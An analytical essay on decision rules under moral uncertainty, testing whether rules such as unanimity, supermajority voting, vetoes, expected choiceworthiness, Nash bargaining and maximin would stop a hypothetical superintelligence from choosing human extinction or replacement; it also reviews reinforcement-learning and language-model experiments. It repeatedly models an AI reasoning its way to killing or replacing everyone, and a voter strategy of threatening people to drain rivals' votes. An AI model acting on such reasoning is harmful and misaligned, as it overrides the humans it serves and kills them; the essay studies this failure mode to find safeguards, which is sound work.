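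The condition compares options within one theory at a time, so it doesn't depend on how anyone matches the theories' scales. Its result for two options also stays the same if the machine adds a third option, splits a theory into versions with the same scores, or changes its credences without moving any to or from zero. If the condition ruled out killing everyone, people would be safe from that under every decision rule that satisfies it.

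### Why nearly everyone accepts it

The argument for the condition is that if one of the machine's theories is true, A is at least as good as B whichever theory that is, and may be better. MacAskill and colleagues think there is an important objection to choosing an option that every theory the agent takes seriously forbids when all those theories permit another. Stefan Riedener's *Uncertain Values* (2021) calls violating the condition a major drawback in a rule. Even Gustafsson and Torpman, who defended My Favourite Theory, revised it so that the agent consults the next theory when the favourite permits every option.

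The best-known objection comes from social ethics, where the philosophers Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve raised it against a similar condition for people. Suppose Antonio and Leonore can either have 20 units of wellbeing each or toss a coin that gives one of them 31 and the other 10. Each expects 20.5 units from the toss, so a Pareto condition for people favours it. But an egalitarian may reject the toss because it is certain to end in inequality. Riedener finds no plausible parallel for moral theories, which have no claim to fair treatment.

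Externalists such as Weatherson reject the condition because they think only the true theory matters. Maximin can also permit violations of it. LEAVE scores 0 on the suffering-focused view, so maximin ranks it no higher than a version that also scores 0 there but does worse on the other three theories.

A machine that is cautious about factual risk can violate the condition even when it is certain of one theory. In Riedener's example, an even chance of 10 or 31 is better than a sure 20 according to the theory, but the cautious agent takes the 20. He finds this very implausible, because someone who is certain of a theory should rank gambles as the theory does. If he is right, a machine should take its attitude to factual risk from its moral theories and not add caution of its own.

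### What the condition excludes

In the shared case, the unanimity condition excludes none of the four options. REPLACE, LEAVE and END each rank first on at least one theory. RESERVE ranks first on none, but every alternative ranks below it on at least one. RESERVE does not rule out REPLACE, because REPLACE scores one point higher on the total view and 30 points higher on the suffering-focused view.

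The condition does exclude killing that no theory favours, such as a version of END that causes needless pain. Every theory ranks that version below the painless one, so the machine must not choose it when the painless one is available. This spares people some pain, but they still die if the machine chooses END. If the painless method were unavailable, the condition might not exclude the painful one, because the suffering-focused view could still rank a brief, painful end above every option that lets life continue.

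To protect people, the condition would have to rank an option that spares them above the options that kill them. RESERVE could play this part if two things were true:

- The reserve costs nothing on the total view.
- No theory with positive credence rates human extinction above the reserve.

Suppose RESERVE scored 100 on the total view and the machine had no credence in the suffering-focused view. RESERVE would equal REPLACE on the total view and beat it by 90 to 0 on the rights view and 60 to 10 on the human-centred view. It would also beat END on all three. A machine that respected the condition could not choose either form of extinction, as long as it had any credence in the rights view or the human-centred view.

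The first requirement fails if each option works as described, because on the total view any resources that people use could support happier minds. But real plans might fail, which could change the answer. Suppose humanity kept one galaxy in a hundred billion. RESERVE would then be better even on the total view if killing everyone raised the chance of the whole project failing by more than one in a hundred billion. However, surviving humans might also wreck the project, perhaps by building a rival superintelligence, and nobody could estimate such tiny risks well enough to know which is larger. The reserve also might not lower total welfare if its inhabitants became digital minds as happy and efficient as the rest, but that would depend on what they chose to do.

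The second requirement is no easier to meet, because strict negative utilitarianism ranks END first and a machine would have to give that theory a credence of exactly zero. Under Bayes's rule, the standard method for revising credences, a theory that starts at zero stays there whatever the machine learns. An open-minded machine would therefore keep some credence in the theory, and even one in a trillion is enough to break unanimity. Safeguards against suffering could lift RESERVE above REPLACE on the suffering-focused view, but the condition could not exclude END as long as that view still ranked it first.

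### Supermajorities, cut-offs and vetoes

One response is to require less than full agreement, or to rule out any option that is gravely wrong under at least one theory. The table shows which options remain in the shared case under each proposal.

| Proposal | Options left |
|---|---|
| Unanimity among all four theories | All four |
| An option is out if theories with 90% of the credence favour another | REPLACE, RESERVE, LEAVE |
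| Unanimity among theories with at least 15% credence | REPLACE, RESERVE, LEAVE |
| Unanimity among theories with at least 30% credence | REPLACE |
| Any theory can veto an option that scores below 20 on it | RESERVE |
| Any theory can veto an option that scores below 50 on it | None |

The 90 per cent rule excludes END, since theories with exactly 90 per cent of the credence rank RESERVE above it. It doesn't exclude REPLACE, because theories with 54 per cent of the credence rank REPLACE above RESERVE. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because at 54 per cent or less, REPLACE defeats all three alternatives. A supermajority rule can overrule a theory that favours extinction if that theory has little credence, but here it fails to exclude REPLACE because the total view scores RESERVE one point lower. If RESERVE lost no points on that view, theories with 90 per cent of the credence would rate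 it at least as high as REPLACE, and a rule that counted ties in RESERVE's favour would exclude both forms of extinction.

Supermajority rules can also produce cycles. Gustafsson notes that they lead to the same kinds of voting paradox as majority rule, only more rarely. Suppose a machine has ten plans and 10 per cent credence in each of ten theories. The first theory ranks the plans from 1 to 10, the second ranks them from 2 to 10 and then 1, the third ranks them from 3 to 10 and then 1 and 2, and so on. Nine theories then rank plan 1 above plan 2, nine rank plan 2 above plan 3, and the pattern continues to plan 10, which nine rank above plan 1. Every plan loses to another by 90 per cent to 10, so the rule excludes them all. A superintelligence with millions of plans could face such cycles at much higher thresholds.

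A minimum credence above 10 per cent also excludes END but, like other credence cut-offs, it depends on how the machine counts theories. If the cut-off were 15 per cent and the machine split the rights view and the human-centred view in half, only the total view would remain, and "unanimity" would require REPLACE.

Vetoes look more promising because they can stop REPLACE. With the veto line at 20 points, only RESERVE survives, since its lowest score is 30. But a low score in the shared case shows only that an option is near the bottom of a list of four. A better version would use each theory's own standards to decide what counts as a grave wrong. On the rights view, killing everyone clearly counts as one. By Häggström's argument, keeping even the Milky Way for humanity may count as one on the total view. If so, the total view blocks RESERVE and LEAVE, the rights view blocks REPLACE and END,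 and no option is left. The machine then needs a default, as it does when bargaining fails, and people are safe only if that default spares them.

One could limit the veto to acts that a theory prohibits in themselves, such as killing. The rights view would then block REPLACE and END, and nothing would block RESERVE or LEAVE, because the total view has no such prohibitions. This protects people in the shared case. But if the machine had even a tiny credence in a deontological theory that forbids it to let people have children, that theory would block RESERVE and LEAVE, and again no option would remain.

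If a theory needed at least 20 per cent credence to use the veto, this theory would lose it and the rights view, at 26 per cent, would keep it. But people's survival would then depend on that threshold and, again, on how the machine counts theories. A defender of the total view could also ask why a prohibition deserves a veto when the loss of 10<sup>34</sup> happy lives doesn't. The likely answer is that killing is worse than failing to create happy people, but the two views disagree about that.

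### Plans that every theory rates worse

A machine can respect unanimity in each decision and still violate it over a series of decisions. Gustafsson shows this with an example that works well with the options of the shared case. A machine has equal credence in the total view and the rights view, and is about to read an argument that will raise its credence in one of them to 60 per cent. If the argument favours the total view, the machine will choose between REPLACE and RESERVE. If it favours the rights view, the choice will be between LEAVE and RESERVE. The scores for this example are:

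| Option | Total view | Rights view |
|---|---:|---:|
| REPLACE | 5 | 1 |
| RESERVE | 4 | 4 |
| LEAVE | 1 | 5 |

Under My Favourite Theory, the machine chooses REPLACE after the first argument and LEAVE after the second. If the total view is true, the argument has a 60 per cent chance of favouring it, so the plan's expected score on that view is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1, or 3.4. The same calculation gives 3.4 on the rights view. Choosing RESERVE in either case would score 4 on both views and spare humanity for certain. My Favourite Theory therefore selects a plan that scores lower on both views and gives humanity an even chance of extinction.

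The gap is much larger with the scores from the shared case. The plan averages 68 on the total view and 60 on the rights view, compared with 99 and 90 for RESERVE.

My Favourite Option, the Borda rule, range normalisation and variance normalisation all lead to the same plan in Gustafsson's example, because each follows the more probable theory when there are two options and two opposed theories. The Nash rule does slightly better. If the default is each theory's worst available outcome, the rule gives REPLACE a 60 per cent chance after the first argument and LEAVE a 60 per cent chance after the second. The expected score is then 3.64 on both theories, which is still below 4.

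If all three options were available after either argument, the normalising rules would choose RESERVE, but My Favourite Theory, My Favourite Option and the Borda rule would not. Gustafsson also gives a longer example in which the stakes don't depend on which theory the argument favours. With the same shift in credence, all these rules, including the normalising ones, lead to a plan that scores 5.3 on both theories when another plan would score 6.

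The machine could avoid the problem by deciding on RESERVE in advance and keeping to that decision. Gustafsson objects that it would then have to ignore the new moral argument, and that the moment when it made its plan has no special authority over later ones. More generally, he argues that a rule which can't compare stakes between theories can use only their two opposed recommendations and a small difference in credence, so it is hard to see how it could avoid following the more credible theory each time. Maximising expected choiceworthiness avoids the problem as long as the machine never changes its exchange rate between theories, even if that rate is arbitrary. If the scores in the table share a scale, RESERVE beats either extreme by 4 to 3.4.

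Expected choiceworthiness can still violate unanimity if the machine uses different credences for different actions. Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, propose such credences for a firefighting robot that can save either scarce insulin or an unconscious patient from a burning hospital. The robot can't reliably predict how many lives the insulin would save, so they argue that it should trust utilitarian calculations less for saving the insulin than for saving the patient. This raises its credence in the other theories when it evaluates saving the insulin.

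In one version of the example, the left room scores higher than the right under both theories. The scores are 1 and 0 under act utilitarianism, and 4 and 3 under two-level utilitarianism, in which an agent normally follows rules and calculates consequences only in unfamiliar situations. When the robot assesses the left room, its credence is 0.6 in act utilitarianism and 0.4 in two-level utilitarianism. When it assesses the right room, its credences are 0.13 and 0.87. The weighted score is then 2.2 for the left room and 2.61 for the right, so the robot goes right.

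Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses in the combined data. They suggest that the violation may be acceptable. However, the violation depends on where one theory's scale starts. Subtracting 3 from both of two-level utilitarianism's scores leaves the theory unchanged, but the robot then goes left, by 1 to 0. A machine that varied its credences as this robot does could choose an extinction that every theory rated worse than letting people live. It would be safer to put doubts about predictions into the scores, by averaging over what might happen to the insulin.

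### From unanimity to a weighted sum

Harsanyi's 1955 theorem was about combining people's preferences. Riedener adapts it to moral theories, using the Pareto condition and a requirement that options equal on every theory are equal overall. If the theories and the machine all rank gambles by expected utility, an option's overall value must then be a weighted sum of its scores on each theory, so one reckless theory can make the machine reckless.

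To rank gambles by expected utility, a theory has to compare every pair of options without going in circles, and it must also satisfy Independence and Continuity. As *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* puts it, Independence requires that adding the same chance of a third prospect to each of two others doesn't change which of them is better. Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is better than B and another is worse.

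A small example shows where the sum comes from. Suppose A scores 10 and 0 on two theories, B scores 0 and 10, and C scores 5 and 5. A fair toss between A and B averages 5 on both theories, so it must be as good overall as C. Because the machine ranks gambles by expected value, the toss's overall value is halfway between A's and B's, so C's is too. A weighted sum fits this pattern. If the first theory has a weight of 2 and the second 3, A is worth 20, B 30 and C 25. Applying the same reasoning to every possible gamble rules out everything except weighted sums.

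The theorem excludes many other rules. Riedener considers a cautious rule that averages the square roots of each theory's expected score. With two equally credible theories, an option that scores 0 on the first and 31 on the second gets about 2.8, and one that scores 30 and 0 gets about 2.7. But a fair toss between them gets about 3.9, because its expected score is 15 on the first theory and 15.5 on the second. This violates Independence, which implies that mixing an option with a worse one can't improve it. The Nash rule can fail in the same way. Riedener adds that no patched version of My Favourite Theory can satisfy all the theorem's conditions without becoming a weighted sum.

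But the theorem doesn't fix the weights. Gustafsson points out that many overall rankings satisfy its conditions, and he thinks the choice between them is arbitrary. In the shared case, each of the four options wins under some set of positive weights, so a machine could satisfy every condition of the theorem and choose any of them. RESERVE wins under the original weights, but multiplying the suffering-focused view's influence by more than about 10.9 makes END win, and multiplying the total view's by more than about 69 makes REPLACE win.

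The theorem doesn't prevent swamping either. Under the Pareto condition, every theory must be able to break a tie between the others, so the total view can't have a weight of zero, and even a tiny weight makes REPLACE win if enough happy lives are at stake.

An absolute ban on killing falls outside the theorem because it violates Continuity. On this view, no number of happy lives can justify even a very small chance of killing someone. Riedener accepts that an agent should probably have some credence in theories that violate Continuity, though he finds them comparatively implausible when the world is finite. He considers completeness, the requirement that every pair of options be comparable, a bigger problem. His theorem is also about theories of how good outcomes are, and he warns of an important difficulty in restating deontological theories in those terms. Someone who believes in an absolute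 ban can therefore accept the theorem and still refuse to weigh killings against happy lives. The ban would then work as a veto, and the machine would have to decide which other theories should also have a veto.

### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Unanimity may also carry less weight than it seems to. Mongin's *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2016) describes a small, poor country whose people all want a bridge to their fast-growing neighbour. Some want it because they expect a large influx of foreign goods and ideas to end a way of life they consider backward. The others want to keep their traditions and expect the bridge to bring a little extra trade without disturbing them. Mongin calls this spurious unanimity and argues that it gives an international funder no reason to build the bridge.

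Suppose the first group thinks the bridge has an 80 per cent chance of bringing a flood of trade, which it values at +1, and a 20 per cent chance of bringing a trickle, which it values at −1. The second group reverses both the probabilities and the values. Both groups therefore give the bridge an expected value of +0.6. But if the first group is right about the facts and the second is right about values, the bridge has an expected value of −0.6.

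Even agreement about a probability can be misleading, which could matter to a superintelligence that consults other AIs before acting. Mongin gives the example of an urn that holds many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball in private and put it back, and both then say that the total number of white balls drawn is probably odd. Each must have drawn a white ball, since anyone who had drawn a black one would think the total was probably zero, which is even. An observer who hears both opinions can therefore work out that the total is two and that both people are wrong. A machine that asked its advisers only for their verdicts on REPLACE could make a similar mistake, so it should ask for their evidence as well.

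Riedener replies that the objection from conflicting factual beliefs doesn't apply to moral theories, because the probabilities of outcomes come from the machine and not from the theories of value. If all the machine's theories favour an option, and one of them is true, that option is better even if the theories give incompatible reasons for it.

But that last step assumes that the true theory is on the machine's list. Suppose the machine could upload everyone by copying their minds into computers and destroying their bodies. On one theory, people survive uploading and humanity's survival is good. On another, uploading ends humanity, which is good because people cause so much suffering. Both theories favour uploading everyone over leaving people as they are. But a third theory, missing from the list, combines the second's claim that uploading ends humanity with the first's claim that humanity's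 survival is good. If it is true, uploading everyone would be a catastrophe, even though both listed theories favour it. If the machine gave the third theory any credence, its theories would no longer be unanimous, so the Pareto condition would no longer require it to upload everyone.

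## What happened when such rules were programmed into artificial agents

Researchers have programmed several of these rules into software and worked out how others would apply to hypothetical robots. None of this work involves a choice about human survival, but some of it reveals problems that are easy to miss when a machine makes only one decision.

### Trolleys on a grid

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. They replaced the usual single reward with a separate score for each moral theory, and fixed the agent's credence in each theory in advance.

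The agent lives on a small grid where a trolley moves one square at a time towards a group of people. If the agent is standing on a switch when the trolley reaches a fork, the trolley turns onto a side track and hits a bystander instead. In some versions the agent can also push a large man in front of the trolley, or trigger a "doomsday" that harms a great many people. The utilitarian theory counts everyone who is harmed, while the deontological theory counts only the people the agent harms.

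Ecoffet and Lehman compared two rules. In Nash voting, a separate program learns to vote for each theory. Every voter has the same budget to spend on votes for or against actions, and the agent weights those votes by its credence in each theory. The method is named after the Nash equilibrium, in which no participant can do better by changing only their own strategy, and is different from the Nash bargaining rule. Variance voting does not allow tactical voting. The agent works out how good each action is on each theory, then rescales these values so that every theory has the same variance, as MacAskill and colleagues recommend.

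In the simplest version, diverting the trolley harms one person and doing nothing harms a larger group. Under Nash voting, the more credible theory always won, however large the group was, because each voter used its whole voting budget on its preferred action. Ecoffet and Lehman call this stakes insensitivity. The problem was less severe when the agent faced two trolleys in a row and the number of people threatened by the second wasn't revealed in advance. The voters then kept some of their budget for the second trolley if the first threatened only a few people.

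Variance voting responded to the stakes even with one trolley, because Ecoffet and Lehman averaged each theory's variance over all the situations the agent could encounter. If they had normalised that decision by itself, the agent would have followed the more credible theory. Suppose half the trolleys threaten two people and half threaten ten. Diverting the trolley is better by 1 or 9 on the utilitarian theory, and always worse by 1 on the deontological theory. After normalisation, the utilitarian differences become about 0.16 and 1.41, while the deontological difference stays at 1. With equal credences, the agent saves the ten but not the two.

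A superintelligence that normalised in this way might treat humanity very differently. Suppose it expects to make 100 decisions, each between two options. The total view has the same amount at stake in all of them, but the rights view has something at stake only in the decision about killing humanity. The rights view would then count ten times as much in that decision as it would if the machine normalised each decision separately. If the stakes were swapped between the two views, the total view would gain the same advantage.

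Another version of the trolley problem offers a compromise. The theories score the actions as follows, where X is the number of people on the main track:

| Action | Utilitarian theory | Deontological theory |
|---|---:|---:|
| Push the large man | −1 | −4 |
| Divert the trolley towards two people | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −X | 0 |

Like RESERVE, diverting the trolley is neither theory's first choice but avoids the worst result on both. The agent never diverted the trolley under Nash voting, apart from minor errors in training. Under variance voting, it did so when the two credences were fairly close. Nash voting did produce some compromises when the voters trained without knowing which theory they would face. Newberry and Ord's delegates likewise agree on RESERVE only because they don't know how the vote will really be decided.

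The doomsday version exposes the same flaw in variance voting as adding TORMENT to the shared case. Doomsday scores −300 on the utilitarian theory and −10 on the deontological one, so both rank it last, and the agent never chose it. But under variance voting, adding it often made the agent do nothing when it would otherwise have diverted the trolley. If ten people are on the main track and the agent normalises that decision by itself, then without doomsday it diverts the trolley when its credence in utilitarianism is above 50 per cent. With doomsday available, the threshold rises to about 77 per cent, because normalising with the −300 score included shrinks the utilitarian difference between one victim and ten.

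Nash voting did not have this problem, though its training was often unstable. Ecoffet and Lehman note that the agent could remove the doomsday option here, but they see no obvious way to extend this fix to more complex cases. They don't recommend either rule over the other, and they expect a trade-off to be unavoidable because of impossibility results such as Arrow's theorem.

They also warn, though they did not test this, that a voter might create high-stakes situations for its rivals so that they run out of votes. In a superintelligence, the total view's voter could threaten people repeatedly until the rights view's voter had no votes left, and then choose REPLACE.

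The agents in these experiments did no moral reasoning. The researchers supplied the scores and credences, so the experiments test how the rules behave, not whether a machine with real moral doubts would adopt one of them.

### Robots on paper and a test of common sense

Szabo and colleagues present the firefighting robot as a worked example and ran no simulation. A variation of the example shows that under maximin, a theory can dominate by assigning enormous losses but not by assigning enormous gains. The robot's original deontological theory gives both rooms large negative scores, and maximin sends the robot to the right. If the theory instead scores the left room at 1,000 and the right at 2,000, the utilitarian scores are lower, so they alone determine the choice and the robot goes left.

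Szabo and Modgil also use the robot only as an example. In their method, a theory's credence, before rescaling, can't exceed the robot's confidence in any relevant feature of the situation. A superintelligence that lost confidence in its predictions about happy minds might therefore shift credence from the total view to the suffering-focused view, even without a new argument for either.

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) describes a planning method that lets designers rank moral theories by priority. In its example, stealing insulin is best under a utilitarian theory, while waiting is best under an absolutist one. The higher-priority theory's assessment comes first, and a separate procedure chooses the plan when theories have equal priority. If the total view ranked first, the machine in the shared case would kill everyone for a gain of one point, as it would under My Favourite Theory.

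Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023), in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, tested a combination of moral theories on written descriptions of everyday behaviour. They trained a language model separately on examples about utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics, then combined the three resulting models' verdicts with equal weights. Their method closely resembles MacAskill and colleagues' one-step combination of Borda scores and variance normalisation. The combined model answered 82.3 per cent of questions about commonsense morality correctly, where guessing would score 50. Alone, the virtue ethics model scored 77.1 per cent, the utilitarian model 76.5 and the deontological model 71.5.

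Combining several imperfect judges often cancels out some of their mistakes, so the improvement may have little to do with moral uncertainty. Takeshita and colleagues did not test moral dilemmas. The people who labelled the utilitarian examples considered only the wellbeing of the person described, not of everyone affected. A model that learned utilitarianism from those labels would have no basis for choosing REPLACE for the sake of minds that don't yet exist.

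Three doctoral students in philosophy also compared the combined model with Delphi, a model trained directly on commonsense judgements. The combined model's answers matched the students' views in 14 of 16 cases, and Delphi's in 13. All three students thought neither model would help an expert in ethics, because neither gave reasons.

### Changing the rule and keeping the credences

Rethink Priorities' *Moral Parliament Tool* shows more directly how much the choice of rule matters. It is a program for donors who are unsure which moral worldview is right. Each worldview has settings for whose interests count, how much future people matter, what makes a life good and how much risk is acceptable. The user gives each worldview a number of delegates and chooses a rule, and the program divides a budget among up to 19 hypothetical charities.

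In one demonstration, Rethink Priorities modelled the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. Rethink Priorities used a 2019 survey to set the mix of delegates, about two-thirds of whom were utilitarians, and a quarter of those were negative utilitarians. The parliament chose among nine projects in global health, animal welfare and the prevention of global catastrophes. The table shows the result under each rule, both in this demonstration and in the shared case.

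| Rule | Where the money went | Choice in the shared case |
|---|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | Preventing global catastrophes | REPLACE |
| Expected choiceworthiness | Shrimp welfare and AI | RESERVE |
| Ranked-choice voting | Shrimp welfare | REPLACE |
| Approval voting | A mix of causes | RESERVE |
| Nash bargaining | One of the widest mixes | Depends on the default |

Ranked-choice voting repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first choices and passes its votes to the next option on each ballot. In the shared case, RESERVE is eliminated first because no theory ranks it first, although theories with 90 per cent of the credence rank it second. END is eliminated next, and its 10 per cent passes to REPLACE, which beats LEAVE by 54 to 46, so the machine kills everyone. Rethink Priorities recognises that this kind of voting can immediately eliminate a widely liked second choice.

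Under approval voting, delegates can vote for as many options as they like. By default, the tool has them approve any option worth at least 80 per cent of their ideal result. In the shared case, RESERVE then gets 70 per cent, LEAVE 46, REPLACE 44 and END 10. Humanity survives at any approval threshold above zero, though above 90 per cent LEAVE wins by only two points. But this rule also fails when TORMENT, the option of torturing everyone, is added. If each theory's scale runs from its worst option to its best, killing everyone then scores at least 95 per cent on the rights and human-centred views. REPLACE ties with RESERVE at 90 per cent, and the machine may choose either.

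Rethink Priorities also changed the stakes while keeping the same delegates. With every worldview equally represented, a campaign to raise awareness of threats to human existence did badly under expected choiceworthiness, Nash bargaining and approval voting. Multiplying the campaign's potential value by ten made it a favourite under the first two rules but not under approval voting. Changing a theory's units does not affect Nash bargaining, but that would rescale the value of every project, and Rethink Priorities raised the value of only one.

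The mixed budgets are a poor guide to what would happen to humanity. By default, the tool assumes that each extra pound given to a charity does less good than the last, so even My Favourite Theory divides the money among several charities. Killing half of humanity would not be a compromise in the way that splitting a budget is. The tool may also misrepresent the rights view, since Rethink Priorities concedes that deontologists might care more about which actions are permissible than about how much value they produce. Rethink Priorities staff spent many hours debating the settings and found it hard to agree.

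In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks imagines a parliament of this kind inside a powerful AI. Utilitarians hold 40 per cent of the seats, and Kantians and virtue ethicists hold 30 per cent each. Perhaps, he writes, the utilitarian delegation "would want to replace us", while the Kantians would be firmly opposed. He suggests a deal that the Kantians have no reason to resist, in which the utilitarians let people live if the AI makes them as happy as possible.

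The utilitarians would give up more in this deal than Hendrycks acknowledges, because the same resources could have supported happier minds. The Kantians also have too few seats to block REPLACE in a majority vote, so people's lives could depend on the virtue ethicists. A deal like RESERVE would be easier to reach, since the utilitarians could use the rest of the universe. Hendrycks claims only that a parliament would probably make a catastrophe less likely.

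### What language models answer

*Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) reports how eight chatbots answered two trolley problems. Seven said they would pull a lever to divert the trolley, and one declined to choose. When the only way to stop the trolley was to push someone in front of it, six rejected pushing, one declined to choose, and Google's Gemini endorsed pushing.

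The common pattern of pulling the lever but not pushing could arise without the models weighing theories against each other. They could be following a single theory that distinguishes redirecting a threat from using someone as a means, or copying the answers that people usually give. Expected choiceworthiness can also produce the pattern. Suppose five people are in danger and an agent has 40 per cent credence in Ecoffet and Lehman's utilitarian theory and 60 per cent in their deontological one, with scores on a common scale. Doing nothing averages −2, pulling the lever −1 and pushing −2.8, so the agent pulls the lever but doesn't push. My Favourite Theory can't produce the pattern from these two theories, because the utilitarian one favours both actions and the deontological one favours neither.

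Researchers could distinguish some of these explanations by varying the number of people in danger or adding an option like doomsday. But they would still be studying a model's answers rather than its actions, and a chatbot that refuses to push a man in a story might cause similar harm when it controls real equipment. Its stated reason for an answer also may not be what produced the answer.

Developers' published specifications also only state how a model should behave. Anthropic's constitution gives broad safety priority over Claude's own ethics. If Claude followed that priority, an argument for REPLACE would not be enough to make it act, whichever decision rule had led it to that conclusion.

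## When no cheap compromise exists or the credences change

Most of the rules that spare people in the shared case do so by selecting RESERVE, which loses only one point on the total view. A machine might have no such option, perhaps because it needed the resources that people live on or couldn't stop them from interfering with its plans. Its credences might also change as it learned more about ethics.

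The table shows how both changes affect each rule's choice. The two "choice" columns use the original credences. The two "threshold" columns give the credence in the total view above which a rule selects REPLACE, if the other three credences shrink in proportion.

| Rule | Choice with RESERVE | Choice without RESERVE | Threshold with RESERVE | Threshold without RESERVE |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| My Favourite Theory | REPLACE | REPLACE | 32% | 32% |
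| Pairwise majority voting | REPLACE | REPLACE | 39% | 39% |
| My Favourite Option | LEAVE | LEAVE | 45% | 45% |
| Borda rule | RESERVE | LEAVE | 52.5% | 52.5% |
| Expected choiceworthiness, equal ranges | RESERVE | LEAVE | 98.2% | 45.9% |
| Expected choiceworthiness, equal variances | RESERVE | LEAVE | 98.2% | 44.5% |
| Nash bargaining from each theory's worst outcome | RESERVE | 48% chance of REPLACE, 52% chance of LEAVE | 98.3%, where a chance of REPLACE first appears | None, as the chance of REPLACE rises gradually |
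| Risk-weighted rule | RESERVE | LEAVE | 99.1% | 47.8% |
| Maximin and minimax regret | RESERVE | Tie | None below 100% | None below 100%, as the tie remains |

### Choosing without RESERVE

Without RESERVE, expected choiceworthiness on equal scales favours LEAVE over REPLACE by only 54.8 to 52.0. If the machine multiplies the total view's scores by s, REPLACE gets 44s + 8 and LEAVE gets 8.8s + 46, so REPLACE wins once s passes about 1.08. With RESERVE available, REPLACE wins only once s passes about 69. Nobody could show that a scale of 1 is right and 1.08 is wrong, so without RESERVE, humanity's survival depends on which scale the machine happens to use.

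Equalising variances makes the result even closer, at 0.314 for LEAVE and 0.297 for REPLACE. The machine would kill everyone if its credence in the total view rose from 44 to 45 per cent. The margin is slightly larger under the risk-weighted rule, because REPLACE wins only if the total view's scale is more than about 1.7 times the others'.

Under the Borda rule, LEAVE beats REPLACE by 1.36 to 1.18, the same lead RESERVE had over REPLACE, and the threshold is also the same. The scores never reflected how small a loss RESERVE was on the total view, so people are no less safe without that option. Their safety still depends on END being on the list, because REPLACE beats LEAVE when those are the only two options.

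Nash bargaining now produces a gamble. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that, for two opposed theories and two options, with each theory's worst outcome as the default, it recommends a lottery in which each option's chance equals the machine's credence in the theory that favours it. The shared case has four theories, but the result is similar: the machine has about a 48 per cent chance of killing everyone. If the default is instead a lottery over which theory decides, no deal is better for every theory, so the machine holds that lottery, which has a 54 per cent chance of causing human extinction.

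Maximin and minimax regret rank the remaining options equally, because each option scores 0 on some theory and 100 on another. A machine that could use lotteries might break the tie by applying maximin to each theory's average score. The best lottery gives REPLACE a 35.7 per cent chance, LEAVE 41.7 per cent and END 22.6 per cent, so it has a 58 per cent chance of killing everyone. It averages 44 on the total, rights and suffering-focused views and slightly more on the human-centred view.

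### Why hedging fades with certainty

Now suppose RESERVE is available again and the machine becomes more confident in the total view. RESERVE scores one point less than REPLACE on that view, but an average of 54.3 points more on the other three theories, weighted by their credences. If p is the machine's credence in the total view, REPLACE has the higher expected choiceworthiness when p is greater than (1 − p) × 54.3, or when p is above about 98.2 per cent.

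As the machine approaches certainty in one theory, the expected loss under that theory approaches the full one point, while the expected benefit under the other theories approaches zero. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest that someone almost certain of consequentialism might still reasonably refuse to kill one person for a somewhat greater good, because they have a small credence that killing is wrong. Expected choiceworthiness can support that refusal only while the remaining doubt is large enough to outweigh the good.

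The smaller the reserve, the less doubt about the total view the machine needs to keep choosing RESERVE over REPLACE. The table shows how much it needs if all the theories have equal scales and the scores on the other theories stay the same.

| Share of the total view's possible value lost to the reserve | Doubt needed to spare humanity |
|---:|---:|
| 20% | 27% |
| 1% | 1.8% |
| 0.01% | 1 in 5,400 |
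| One part in a hundred billion | 1 in 54 billion |

A machine could hardly be confident enough for its doubt to fall below the last figure. But if the total view counted a million times as much as the others, the machine would need a doubt of about 1 in 54,000 to keep even that tiny reserve.

Hedging fades in a similar way under Nash bargaining. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, two options each score 1 on one theory and 0 on the other, and a third scores 0.7 on both. With worst outcomes as the default, the third option wins when the credence in each theory is between 0.3 and 0.7. The upper limit matches the score because, with two theories, a compromise that gives a theory 70 per cent of its possible gain is no longer chosen with certainty once the machine's credence in that theory passes 70 per cent.

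RESERVE gives the total view 99 per cent of its possible gain. With four theories, the machine chooses RESERVE alone until its credence in the total view exceeds about 98.3 per cent. Above that, it mixes in a chance of REPLACE instead of switching all at once. The chance is about 35 per cent at a credence of 99 per cent and about 95 per cent at 99.9 per cent.

Maximin doesn't fade this way because it ignores how probable the theories are. It picks RESERVE, whose worst score is 30, over REPLACE, whose worst score is 0, whether the machine's doubt about the total view is one in two or one in a trillion. If the doubt falls to zero, the machine switches to REPLACE.

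Under maximin and minimax regret, people are safe only while the machine keeps some credence in the rights view or the human-centred view. If only the total and suffering-focused views remain, REPLACE's worst score is 60 while RESERVE's is still 30, so both rules favour REPLACE, which kills everyone.

Hedging faces a further problem if a superintelligence can eventually settle which moral theory is true. A machine with 44 per cent credence in the total view and 10 per cent in the suffering-focused view should expect the same chances of becoming certain of each. Unless it has bound itself to RESERVE, certainty of either view would lead it to choose REPLACE or END, so by its own estimate humanity faces a 54 per cent chance of extinction however carefully the machine hedges in the meantime. Binding itself would remove the danger, but the machine would have to keep its promise even after concluding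 that keeping it was wrong.

### What philosophers believe

The credences in the shared case are invented, but surveys of philosophers offer one way to replace them with real figures. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports the results of the 2020 PhilPapers survey, which 1,785 of the 7,685 invited philosophers completed. Respondents could accept or lean towards more than one answer, so the percentages for ethical theories add up to more than 100.

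| View in normative ethics | Accept or lean towards it | Choose only this view |
|---|---:|---:|
| Virtue ethics | 37.0% | 25.0% |
| Deontology | 32.1% | 19.7% |
| Consequentialism | 30.6% | 21.4% |
| Other | 18.2% | – |

The total view is only one form of consequentialism, so 30.6 per cent is a generous estimate of its support. If the machine gave the total view that much credence and kept the other three views in the same proportions to one another, every rule would tell it to spare humanity when RESERVE was available and the scales were equal. My Favourite Theory would do so only because the rights view, at about 32 per cent, would be slightly more probable than the total view. Without RESERVE, Nash bargaining would still give REPLACE a chance of about 36 per cent, and maximin would still end in a tie.

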